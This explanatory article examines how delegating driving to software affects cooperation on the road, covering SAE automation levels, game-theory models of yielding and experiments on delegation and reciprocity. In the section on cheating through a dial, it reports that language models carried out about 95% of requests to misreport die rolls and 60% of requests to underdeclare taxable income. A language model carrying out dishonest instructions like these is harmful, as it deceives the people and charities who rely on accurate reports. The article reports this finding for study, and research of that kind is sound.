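# Self-driving cars as delegated decision-makers: what happens to cooperation on the road

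## What does a person hand over when a car drives itself?

A self-driving car is a car whose software does part or all of the driving. The term covers everything from a family car that keeps its lane on the motorway while its owner watches the road to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. "Automated car" is the neutral name for all of these. A driverless car needs no human driver in it, while a supervised system steers, brakes and accelerates but needs a person to watch the road and stay responsible.

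Public argument about self-driving cars is mostly about crashes, but driving also involves other people in everyday ways. A driver decides how much room to give a cyclist, whether to let a car in from a side street and how closely to follow the car ahead. These choices affect other road users' time, comfort and safety. People who switch on driving software delegate some of these choices, which means they let a machine make decisions they would otherwise make themselves, either by instructing it beforehand or by letting it act. Delegation could make roads more cooperative, because software doesn't get angry or rushed. It could also make them less cooperative if people find it easier to be selfish through a machine than in person. The outcome depends partly on exactly what the driver hands over.

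### Three layers of decision

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers. Salvucci (2006) used them in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, a study of how to simulate drivers, and SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard from which the car industry takes its vocabulary, uses them to define what counts as driving. The strategic layer covers whether to make a trip, when, where to and by which roads. The tactical layer covers decisions during the trip, such as when to overtake, how fast to go and whether to yield to a merging car. The operational layer covers the small steering and pedal corrections that keep a car in its lane or take it round a sudden obstacle, most of which a practised driver makes without thinking.

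Each layer of driving affects other people differently. A route choice adds a car to a road and slows many strangers by an amount none of them notices. A tactical choice usually affects a particular person, such as a pedestrian at the kerb or a driver waiting in a side street. Operational control is mostly skill, although hard braking affects whoever is following. Most of what people mean by courtesy on the road is therefore tactical, and a driver who delegates only the steering gives up little control over it.

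J3016 groups the tactical and operational layers as the "dynamic driving task" and leaves out the strategic layer, so a car can reach the highest level of automation while a person still picks the destination and departure time. But SAE International notes that a ride-hailing fleet may also automate its timing, its routes and even its choice of destination to suit the operator's purposes. Private cars are heading the same way. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told investors in October 2026 that new mapping software would "take over all of the navigation functions", according to Teslarati's *Tesla is building its own maps to fix Navigation issues* (2026). The software is meant to learn from the preferences of the owner and of the whole fleet. A company that routes that many cars has a large influence on which streets fill up.

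### Who steers, who watches, who takes over

J3016 sorts driving software into six levels. Most of the levels differ in who steers and works the pedals, who watches the road, and who must be ready to take over when the software fails or reaches the limit of the conditions its makers designed it for.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
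| 0, no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | Software does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | Software | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | Software | Software | Person, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4, high automation | Software | Software | Software | Limited conditions |
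| 5, full automation | Software | Software | Software | Wherever a skilled person could drive |

The usual example of Level 1 is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car in front. Level 2 software steers and controls speed at once while a person supervises it. As a rule of thumb for these lower levels, *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the standard, treats anyone who has to pay attention as still driving. At Level 3 the software also watches the road. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must respond to a request to take over, and the software should keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues one. Level 4 software deals with its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights, so the people inside are passengers and may sleep. Level 5 would do the same on any road and in any weather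 that an ordinary skilled driver could manage. No such car exists, and Level 3 cars are very rare, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety [IIHS], 2026).

An automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can run at Level 1 on a country road, Level 3 in a motorway jam and Level 4 while it parks itself. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. The level also describes the role a person is supposed to play, so someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. The level does not determine who is legally responsible for a crash.

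The scale is least informative about cooperation between drivers at Level 2. The levels set minimum abilities, so a Level 2 system may do much more than keep its lane. Tesla's supervised software, sold as Full Self-Driving, also changes lanes and turns at junctions, but it counts as Level 2 because its user must watch. In such a car the software may determine whether a merging driver gets a gap, although under the standard the human is still the driver.

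### Three ways to delegate

Drivers hand over the least to assistance features that step in briefly. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment when a collision is close, and lane-keeping assistance nudges a drifting car back. J3016 leaves both off its scale because they intervene only briefly and the person keeps driving throughout. Neither feature makes choices about courtesy. If either changes how people treat each other, it does so through the driver, who may leave a smaller gap knowing the car can brake by itself.

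A driver who gives the car an instruction in advance hands over more. By setting the cruise control to 120 km/h with the shortest following distance available, the driver decides at a calm moment how to treat every car ahead for the next hour, before knowing who will be in them. The machine then carries out that decision, and a friendly wave or an angry horn changes nothing unless the driver intervenes. Manufacturers decide which settings are available, and people disagree about whether they should.

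When the software does all the driving, the passenger chooses little more than the destination. Engineers' earlier work determines how long the car waits at a crossing and how firmly it pushes into a queue, and it applies across the fleet. An inconsiderate human driver annoys only the people he meets, whereas a robotaxi setting, considerate or not, affects how thousands of cars behave at once.

Ordinary cars combine several kinds of delegation. On one commute, the owner of a supervised self-driving car may rely on a speed setting they chose last month, let the software choose the lane, and have emergency braking ready throughout.

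### Automated cars on the road in late 2026

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs robotaxis in several US cities. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles, based on the company's recall filings. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. A week earlier, California had barred the cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Its safety record on city streets is strong. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. It also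 reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The human figure is adjusted upward for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about three quarters. An independent IIHS analysis of data from 2021 to 2024 found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report, though only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so older data may not reflect how the current cars drive. Crash rates are also weak evidence of how readily the cars give way.

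Supervised systems are far more common, so the typical person who delegates driving today still sits in the driver's seat and has to watch. Tesla had 1.74 million paying users of Full Self-Driving worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and three quarters of its new North American cars came with it, up from 55% a quarter earlier (Stumpf, *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*). General Motors and Ford sell Level 2 systems too. Tesla also runs a small driverless service, which added the purpose-built Cybercab in Austin in September. By the end of that month the service had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres, less than 1% of Waymo's distance (Su Yang, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”*, a Chinese report on the company's results). Tesla promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars next year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings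 call*).

### Why driving takes cooperation

Traffic law settles many conflicts in advance but largely leaves others to drivers, such as whether a queue should open up for a car leaving a petrol station, or how far each of two cars should move over on a country lane. Drivers settle these within seconds, with strangers they will probably never meet again. They cannot talk, so they use lights, horn, hands and the movement of the car, and J3016 includes signalling and gesturing in the driving task. Missing a signal can cause a crash. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer waved it to a halt, but cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer and it rolled forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies's report on the recall filing.

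Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, gives a precise way to describe such encounters. Take two drivers, A and B, who can each cooperate (give some room or time to the other) or defect (keep it). Four payoffs describe the result. R is what each gets if both cooperate, and P what each gets if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The letters stand for reward, punishment, sucker's payoff and temptation. The encounter is a social dilemma, by the definition in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), when all of the following hold:

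- R > P: both are better off if both cooperate than if neither does.
- R > S: cooperating together is better than cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: two cooperators earn more between them than a cooperator and a defector.
- T > R or P > S: a driver has some reason to defect, either greed (T > R, exploiting a cooperator pays best) or fear (P > S, cooperating alone is worst).

Taken literally, these conditions also fit cases that are not dilemmas in the ordinary sense. For example, a country might have no rule about which side of the road to use, and keeping right might work slightly better than keeping left. Two drivers who keep right get 2 each, two who keep left get 1 each, and a mismatch gives both 0. If keeping right counts as cooperating, this case meets every condition, yet keeping left is hardly selfish. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) rules out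 this example by also requiring T > P, meaning that each party always prefers the other to cooperate.

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) sorts the remaining cases by motive. Greed without fear produces the chicken game, in which each party wants the other to give way and both lose most if neither does. For example, two cars meet on a lane that is just wide enough for both if each puts two wheels on the verge. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

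| Chicken game | B moves over | B holds the middle |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves over** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A holds the middle** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Holding the middle is best if the other car moves over and disastrous if it does not. If the lane has room for only one car at a time, two drivers who both stop to let the other through waste time and get perhaps 2 each, while one going and one waiting still gives 4 and 1. T + S is now 5 and 2R is only 4, so the third condition fails. Game theorists still call this chicken, but the best arrangement over repeated meetings is to take turns, which gives each driver 2.5 on average.

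Greed and fear together create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, when two cars approach each other at night on an unlit road, each driver can dip the headlights or keep them on full beam.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B dips | B keeps full beam |
|---|---|---|
| **A dips** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
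| **A keeps full beam** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Full beam shows each driver more of the road whether or not the other dips, so two drivers who think only of their own view dazzle each other. The payoffs assume that drivers think this way. A driver who also considers that a blinded stranger may drift across the centre line might prefer both dipping to being the only one on full beam. T, the payoff for being the only one on full beam, then falls below R, the payoff for both dipping. Greed is no longer a reason to stay on full beam, but fear that the other driver won't dip still is.

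In a stag hunt, fear is the only reason not to cooperate. Cooperation is best for both people but risky for anyone who doubts the other. For example, if two drivers in neighbouring lanes of stop-and-go traffic both leave a generous gap ahead, they can roll along steadily instead of braking and starting again. If only one does, the other slips into the gap and gains a place, but the braking continues.

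| Stag hunt | B leaves a gap | B closes up |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves a gap** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A closes up** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, A does better to leave a gap whenever B is more likely than not to leave one. On the narrow lane, A does better to hold the middle once A thinks B is more likely than not to move over. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's best choice is the same whatever A expects B to do. A car that other drivers know will always give way would therefore encourage them to cooperate in a stag hunt but to push past it in a game of chicken.

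## Do people choose more cooperatively when they instruct a machine in advance?

Choosing a car's settings before a journey could make drivers more cooperative, because nobody has yet cut in or honked at them, or less cooperative, because the car will carry out any unfriendly act for them. Experiments, mostly computer games played for small sums of money, have found both effects.

### Air conditioning at a standstill

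The main evidence that people cooperate more when they instruct a machine in advance comes from *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), which reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers in all. In the first, 96 Americans played online in groups of four. Each player imagined being in a stopped car and chose whether to turn on the air conditioning, which made that player more comfortable but used energy at everyone's expense. The four chose simultaneously, could not talk to each other, and repeated the choice ten times.

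This is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that turning on the air conditioning gives a player 2 points of comfort but takes 1 point from each of the four players, including that player.

| Your points if... | No other player turns it on | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You leave it off** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| **You turn it on** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

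Turning it on leaves you 1 point better off whatever the others do. But each player loses 2 points if all four turn it on, and nothing if all four leave it off.

Half the participants chose whether to turn on the air conditioning each time the car stopped, and the other half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off significantly more often, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*. The effect did not depend on participants' social value orientation, the weight a person gives to another's gain relative to their own, so it was not limited to people who were already generous.

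Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, summarises the four follow-up experiments. One traced the extra cooperation to the salience of the short-term reward, which stood out less to people who were writing a program. Another let participants reprogram the car during the game, and they still cooperated more than people who made the choice directly. A third varied how the other players behaved. Participants adjusted their programs to the treatment they had received, but programmers remained more cooperative whether the others cooperated or competed. The last experiment removed the car and posed the dilemma in abstract terms, and the effect appeared again.

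The finding about experience matters on the road because a commuter who has been cut off all week might well choose a pushier setting. The abstract version suggests that the effect is general, but it also shows that the car contributed little to it. Nobody in these games had to judge a gap in traffic, and selfish choices harmed a group of four, whereas on a real road they often harm one particular person.

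Earlier work on people who act through human intermediaries had led the team to expect machine representatives to make people more selfish, Gratch said in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

### Paying into a common pot

In the air-conditioning game, each selfish choice does a little harm. Other joint efforts succeed only if people contribute enough in total. Researchers study these with the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must fill a common pot to a target over many rounds or risk losing everything its members have kept.

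In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six players each received 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into the pot. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it. When all six pay 2 units a round, the pot reaches exactly 120 and each keeps 20. A player who then pays nothing makes the group miss the target and has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Paying a fair share is therefore the best choice as long as the others do too, much as in a stag hunt. But a player who expects the others to overpay can save money by paying less.

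Some participants played the game themselves. Others picked one of five ready-made software agents to play for them, or set up their own agent by choosing its opening payment and how it should react when the rest of the group paid more or less than a chosen amount. In other groups, three people played alongside three agents.

| Who made the payments | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
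| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents, each picked from a menu of five | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that participants had set up | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

In total, the groups of agents succeeded 20 times out of 23 and the groups of people 8 times out of 12. With so few groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of delegation about one time in six, even if delegation made no difference. People's choices of agent are more persuasive. Compared with the predictions of a model of human play, people who picked from the menu were less likely to choose the agent that never pays and more likely to choose the one that always pays 4. Among those who set up their own agent, 31% had it pay 2 every round, only 8% had it pay nothing, and another 41% had it pay more when the others paid less.

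That last pattern is generous but also lopsided. Delegation widened the spread of earnings, because a compensating agent ends up subsidising a stingy one.

The mixed groups are this experiment's closest match to mixed traffic, and they succeeded barely more often than all-human groups. The researchers had chosen the agents for these groups from successful all-agent groups, hoping their example would encourage people to cooperate. After the second round, people in successful mixed groups did pay the full 4 units more often than people in successful all-human groups.

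People also misjudged their machine partners. Players didn't know which members of their group were agents, and afterwards the researchers asked them whether humans or agents had paid more. In the groups that failed, 80% of the 15 human players said humans had, although the agents had paid marginally more. In the successful groups, 48% of the 33 human players said the same, although the agents had paid about 8% more. The researchers interpreted the answers from failed groups as a sign that people blame machines when things go wrong. Fifteen people provide only weak evidence for that, but the mistake could matter on the road, because a driver who wrongly expects automated cars to be selfish has less reason to give way to them.

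### Good intentions, poor aim

A larger follow-up with 460 people in 115 groups again found a tendency to cooperate, but not the higher success rate. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) gave each member of a four-person group 40 coins and set the group a target of 80 coins after ten rounds. They lowered the risk of losing everything to 50%. Some players could contribute 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, and others any whole number from 0 to 4.

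Delegators used a table to set how much their agent would pay in the first round, and how much it would pay in later rounds for each possible average payment by the others in the round before. They could also choose an amount in the pot at which the agent would switch to a second table. After the game, the researchers announced an unexpected second game with the same group and let delegators revise their instructions.

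Delegators contributed to the pot in more rounds than people who played in person, in both games and with either three or five options. With three options, groups of delegates also contributed more in total than groups that played in person, but they reached the target no more often. With five options, roughly half of the groups of delegates reached the target in each game, compared with 91% of the groups that played in person.

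With three options, groups of delegates contributed 91.78 coins on average in the first game and 79.85 in the second, so the owners' corrections brought the average almost exactly to the target. But individual groups' totals varied widely, and when totals are spread evenly around a target, about half of them fall short.

Groups in this game earn less on average when their total contributions fall a little above or below the 80-coin target. A group starts with 160 coins between its members. If it pays in exactly 80, it keeps the other 80 for certain. If it pays nothing, it has a 50% chance of losing all 160, so at this level of risk giving up from the start is also worth 80 on average. A group that pays in 76 has 84 coins left and a 50% chance of losing them, so it keeps 42 on average. Overshooting wastes less, since a group that pays in 92 keeps 68.

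People who play in person avoid near misses by watching the pot and adjusting in the last few rounds. An agent can only follow its table and a single switching point. Most delegators wrote conditional instructions, and only 16 of the 284 had their agent pay the same amount in every case. The total therefore depended on how four sets of instructions interacted, which none of the four delegators could foresee. For example, if each delegator has the agent open with 1 coin and then match the average of the others, every agent pays 1 coin a round for the whole game. The pot ends at 40, half the target, even though all four delegators were willing to match a payment of 2.

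The same weakness could show up on the road. A car that always leaves a two-second gap helps other drivers on average, but it does little for a lorry driver who needs three seconds to merge and would have got them from an attentive human driver.

Delegators whose group missed the target in the first game raised their payments in the second, whereas groups that had failed while playing in person tended to pay even less than before. Terrucha and colleagues take this to mean that delegators treat a shortfall as a mistake and do not feel betrayed. Between the games, delegators could see how the others had programmed their agents, which may have made a low payer look unlucky instead of greedy. But the contrast depends on very few cases, because only seven of the 44 groups that played in person failed the first game, compared with 29 of the 71 groups of delegates.

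The researchers point to several differences that might explain why delegation raised success in 2022 but not in 2025. The earlier groups were larger, which makes coordination harder for people, and the 90% risk may have provoked stronger emotions about selfish partners. Human players also had only three options in the earlier experiment, compared with five in the later one. With five options, a player could be a little selfish by paying 1 coin, and the others may have minded that less than paying nothing.

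### Cheating through a dial

In the studies described so far, people who gave instructions in advance had intentions at least as good as those of people who acted for themselves. In experiments on honesty, their intentions were often worse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which participants roll a die in private and report the result, earning 1 US cent for a reported 1, 2 cents for a 2 and so on up to 6. Nobody else can tell whether any single report is false. Over ten rolls, an honest reporter earns about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

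The 597 people in the first study either reported their own rolls or had a machine report for them. Different groups had different ways of instructing the machine.

| How the rolls were reported | What the participant decided | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | The number to report after each roll | About 95% |
| By a machine following rules | Which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
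| By a machine learning from examples | Which of three sets of past reports to train it on: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| By a machine pursuing a goal | A position on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 participants decide whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction was available, and their honesty followed the same pattern as in the first study. This design is useful because drivers usually choose whether to switch on a machine, while most delegation experiments require people to use one.

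Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine and avoid thinking about it. The researchers had expected writing rules to be as uncomfortable as lying in person, so the fall in honesty from 95% to 75% surprised them.

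In later studies, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of them asked for some cheating on the die rolls, roughly the same share as among those who wrote rules, and the share was about the same whether they were instructing a human assistant or a machine. When participants had to declare earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they were slightly more willing to cheat through a machine, telling machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and human assistants 85.0%.

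The large difference was in how often the assistants complied. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though complying earned them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Telling the models in general terms to be honest and fair reduced compliance somewhat. A flat ban on misreporting in that task, attached to the user's own instructions, worked best.

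A chauffeur might refuse to drive two metres from the bumper in front, but cruise control will hold whatever distance the driver selects. Any limit has to come from the range of distances the manufacturer offers, though newer models may behave differently.

### Why do the results disagree?

Fernández Domingos and colleagues favour commitment as the reason delegation helps. People often start a joint effort with good intentions, then stop, out of anger or fear of being the only one contributing, when they see someone else holding back. Their delegate carries on with the original plan. This fits the collective-risk game, where much of the failure to cooperate comes from fear of what others will do. But commitment cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the air-conditioning game also cooperated more when they could reprogram the car at any time.

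Salience accounts for that result better. Someone who plans ahead is not yet sitting in a hot car, so comfort competes less strongly with the interests of the group. The evidence for what participants were thinking is less direct than for what they chose, and Pacific Standard describes the weaker focus on reward only as the "apparent" cause. If it is the cause, the machine may matter little. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports that participants bargained more fairly through an agent than in person. Yet Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that de Melo's team has found the same fairness in people who stated beforehand what they would do in each possible situation, with no agent to program. On this account, a driver who resolved each morning to let people merge, and kept to it, would behave as well as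 one who programmed a car to do so.

The die-rolling results seem to conflict with the salience explanation, because participants who wrote rules in advance were less honest than those who reported each roll as it came. A possible reason is that 95% of people were honest in person, so thinking ahead couldn't make them much more honest, while anything that encouraged dishonesty would be noticeable. In the air-conditioning game, many people chose selfishly in the moment, so there was more selfishness that thinking ahead could reduce.

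When delegating makes people behave worse, the cause is probably moral distance, the feeling of being less answerable for an act when someone or something else carries it out. This effect has long been known with human intermediaries. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could pick someone to divide money on their behalf, and tended to pick whoever would give the least away. Other people also seem to hold delegators less answerable. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, in *Hiding behind machines* (2022), found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine than when they delegated to a person.

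If moral distance were the only cause, people who programmed the car in the air-conditioning game would also have been more selfish, but de Melo's team did not find this. Vague instructions help to explain the difference. Participants who programmed the car had to decide whether the air conditioning would be on, just as a driver would, whereas participants who turned the dial towards profit never had to mention a false report. People were more honest the more exactly they had to state what the machine would do, and the gap in honesty between setting rules and turning the dial was three times as large as the gap between setting rules and reporting in person.

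The two lines of research also differ in who stands to lose. In the cooperation games, a selfish program hurts the other players, who can respond to it. In the die task, the money comes from the researchers' budget, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social component. Even when other players are involved, though, people don't always delegate cooperatively. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, several experiments on trading and negotiation found that people programmed their agents to bargain more selfishly than people usually do face to face, the opposite of what de Melo's team reported. Perhaps people who are told to negotiate assume the goal is to win. If so, the wording of a car's settings could matter too, since "arrive sooner" suggests a contest in a way that "leave room for merging cars" does not.

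### Which of these situations is most like a car?

A following-distance button resembles the rule-writing condition, because the driver picks a definite behaviour and can picture what it means for the car ahead. A menu of driving styles that runs from relaxed to hurried, as some menus in today's cars roughly do, is more like the dial. It describes how the journey will feel to the person in the car, but not what will happen to everyone else. The menu also resembles the five ready-made agents in the 2022 experiment, and people chose well among those. But those agents had plain behaviours, such as paying 2 units every round, and were labelled only with letters, so no name made one sound better than another.

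Software that learns from its owner resembles the training-data condition, in which half the participants stayed honest. Tesla says its new navigation software will learn from owners' preferences. An owner who often cuts through a residential street may teach the car to do it every day without having asked for that. But participants in the experiment knew they were choosing data to train a machine, while a driver may not think about what the car is learning, and so has no moral discomfort to avoid.

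A robotaxi passenger doesn't tell the car how to behave, so its engineers make the choices that participants made in the experiments. Engineers have more time than a volunteer in an online study and can test how their rules interact, which should reduce the precision problem. They also have commercial reasons to keep journeys short. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' announcement of the 2019 results, de Melo said that governments and manufacturers are likely to share these decisions with the people who use the machines, and that their interests will conflict. The experiments do not test how such a group would choose.

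Even in a private car, the owner has little say, since the manufacturer also decides which setting is the default and what each one does at a junction. Participants in the 2022 experiment cared about having a say. Most would rather play the game themselves next time, but those who had set up their own agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from the menu.

Drivers can also change their minds on the road, and the reprogramming experiment suggests that cooperation can survive that. However, a driver can brake or override the software whenever another car does something annoying, so annoyance can again influence the decision. Some kinds of cooperation depend on reacting in the moment. Two drivers who keep meeting on a narrow lane can take turns, but *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et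 al., 2023) found that this habit broke down under automatic steering. An instruction given before the journey cannot account for whose turn it is unless the car keeps track.

Buyers also influence how cars behave on the road by choosing which one to own. In an additional study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an assistant based on its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest assistants, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. In the collective-risk game, by contrast, people chose agents that contributed money, but those contributions also helped to protect the owner's own money. A car that leaves a steady gap in stop-and-go traffic may similarly benefit its owner by giving a smoother ride. A car that never pushes into a queue has no such benefit for its owner, so someone comparing two cars by how quickly they get to work would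 have a reason to buy the other one.

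## Does driver assistance weaken give-and-take between drivers?

The people in those experiments told a machine what to do before the game began, whereas a driver with emergency assistance keeps driving. But a driver who knows the car will dodge an oncoming vehicle has less reason to slow down on a narrow lane, or to work out with the other driver who should go first.

### Ten meetings on a single-lane road

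Shirado et al. studied this with 300 people in 150 pairs. The players used a web browser at home to drive palm-sized robot cars on a model landscape with a single road. A camera on each car showed its driver the view ahead. The two cars drove towards each other from opposite ends of the road. A player could move off the road to let the other car pass, but then lost 75% of their speed.

Each player could earn up to US$1.50 in a round. This bonus shrank steadily to zero over 30 seconds, and a crash paid nothing. Both players therefore wanted to stay on the road, but they crashed if neither left it. This is the one-car version of the chicken game. Each pair played ten rounds together, which gave them time to start taking turns.

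Every car warned its driver when it got close to something, and drivers in the manual condition had no other help. Automatic braking also stopped the car once, at a fixed distance from the obstacle, but the driver then had to decide what to do and could still crash. Automatic steering swerved the car off the road at the last moment. Two oncoming cars swerved in opposite directions, so they missed each other even if neither driver did anything. Some pairs had both systems. Both players in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the other player saw only while the sender's car was in view.

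The main experiment had 15 pairs in each of the eight combinations. The table gives shares of all rounds. Turn-taking includes only rounds in which the players alternated, so it excludes pairs in which the same person always yielded.

| Assistance | One car gave way, no messages | Turn-taking, no messages | Turn-taking, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (manual) | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
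| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Manual drivers without messages crashed in 10.7% of rounds. In more than half of the rounds, both cars left the road, so both drivers lost time. Automatic braking made it significantly more likely that one driver would give way but had no clear effect on crashes or turn-taking. Automatic steering significantly reduced crashes but almost ended giving way.

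Taking turns requires one driver to yield and the other to return the favour in a later round. Shirado et al. found that the first concession was more likely to work when the yielding car moved aside slowly and at a distance, because the other driver then had time to notice and keep going. Automatic braking helped by slowing the cars down. Drivers with automatic steering sped up instead, so even when one swerved first, it was usually too late for the other to benefit. On 97% of occasions without messages, drivers with automatic steering were still on the road when the warning came. They left the swerve to the car in 88.3% of cases.

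The messages mattered more for returning the favour. Manual drivers sent at least one message 42.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for drivers with automatic steering. Cars with automatic steering also approached each other so fast that many messages appeared after the cars had passed. Drivers in that group both sent and received a message only 5.3% of the time.

Shirado et al. also conclude that automatic steering made drivers more self-centred. They calculated each driver's social value orientation as an angle, where zero means that the driver gives no weight to the other's gain. The share of cases within 2.5 degrees of zero, which they scored as purely self-interested, rose from 13.6% in manual driving to 79.3% with automatic steering. But they gave drivers no credit for automatic swerves, because the drivers did not intend them as favours. With automatic steering, the purely self-interested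 share was 88.0% without messages and 70.7% with them. The car swerved automatically in 88.3% and 71.0% of cases, respectively. These figures nearly match, so the angle seems mostly to measure how often the system stepped in, and it is weak evidence about how much the drivers cared about each other.

### How automatic steering changes the payoffs

In each round, b is the benefit of driving the whole road without obstruction, c is the cost of swerving by hand, and c* is the cost of an automatic swerve. Suppose b is 1.50, the top bonus in the experiment, and, for illustration, c is 0.60 and c* is 0.50.

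| Your payoff if... | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight, manual car** | 0 | 1.50 |
| **You go straight, automatic steering** | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| **You swerve by hand, either car** | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In a manual car, a driver facing someone who won't yield does better by yielding, which earns 0.90 instead of nothing. With automatic steering, not yielding earns 1.00 in that situation, so going straight is better than swerving by hand whatever the other driver does. If both drivers reason this way, both cars swerve automatically and each driver earns 1.00 every round. If they took turns yielding, each would alternate between 1.50 and 0.90, averaging 1.20.

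The system thus turns yielding into a favour that costs the yielding driver 0.10 and gives the other driver an extra 0.50. Over ten rounds, two drivers could easily do well by exchanging such favours, but one of them has to yield first.

Shirado et al. say that automatic steering turns the chicken game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is partly right, because going straight is now the best choice whatever the other driver does. But in a prisoner's dilemma, both players also do better by cooperating than by both acting selfishly. Here, two drivers who both swerve by hand get 0.90 each, less than the 1.00 each they get by both going straight. Their combined payoff is higher than when both go straight only if exactly one of them swerves, and they can share that gain fairly only if they meet again.

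Taking turns costs each driver half of c per round on average, while relying on the automatic swerve costs each driver c* every round. Taking turns is therefore better only if c* is more than half of c. If c is 0.60 and c* is 0.20, drivers have no reason to take turns, because each would earn 1.30 a round by relying on the system and 1.20 by taking turns.

The earnings suggest that the experiment may have been close to this second case. People with automatic steering reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner than manual drivers on average, which was worth 12.5 cents a round. They earned more than any other group, and more than the players who took turns successfully. A likely reason is that a driver who yields on purpose has to leave the road early and drive slowly beside it, while the automatic swerve comes at the last moment and the driver can steer straight back. No pair took turns with automatic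 steering, so we don't know what such a pair would have earned. But these drivers do not seem to have lost much money by not taking turns.

Drivers with automatic steering may have lost something other than money. With messages available, they earned 65.4 cents a round, while manual drivers earned 55.8 cents. Shirado et al. describe the 14.7% difference as a surcharge that manual drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned people to the groups, so nobody chose to pay it, and the difference is weak evidence of how much people value reciprocity. The survey after the game is more useful evidence. Players were more satisfied with the other driver when that driver had given way to them, regardless of their own earnings. However, automatic steering did not change their overall satisfaction with the other driver.

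### Helping with a decision or making it

Automatic braking and automatic steering both reduce the work of avoiding a collision, but they had opposite effects on giving way. Shirado et al. attribute the difference to whether drivers still have to decide who goes first. Automatic braking gives drivers time but leaves that decision to them, whereas automatic steering makes it unnecessary because both cars get out of the way. On this view, assistance can preserve or even encourage cooperation when it supports a human decision, but undermines cooperation when it replaces that decision.

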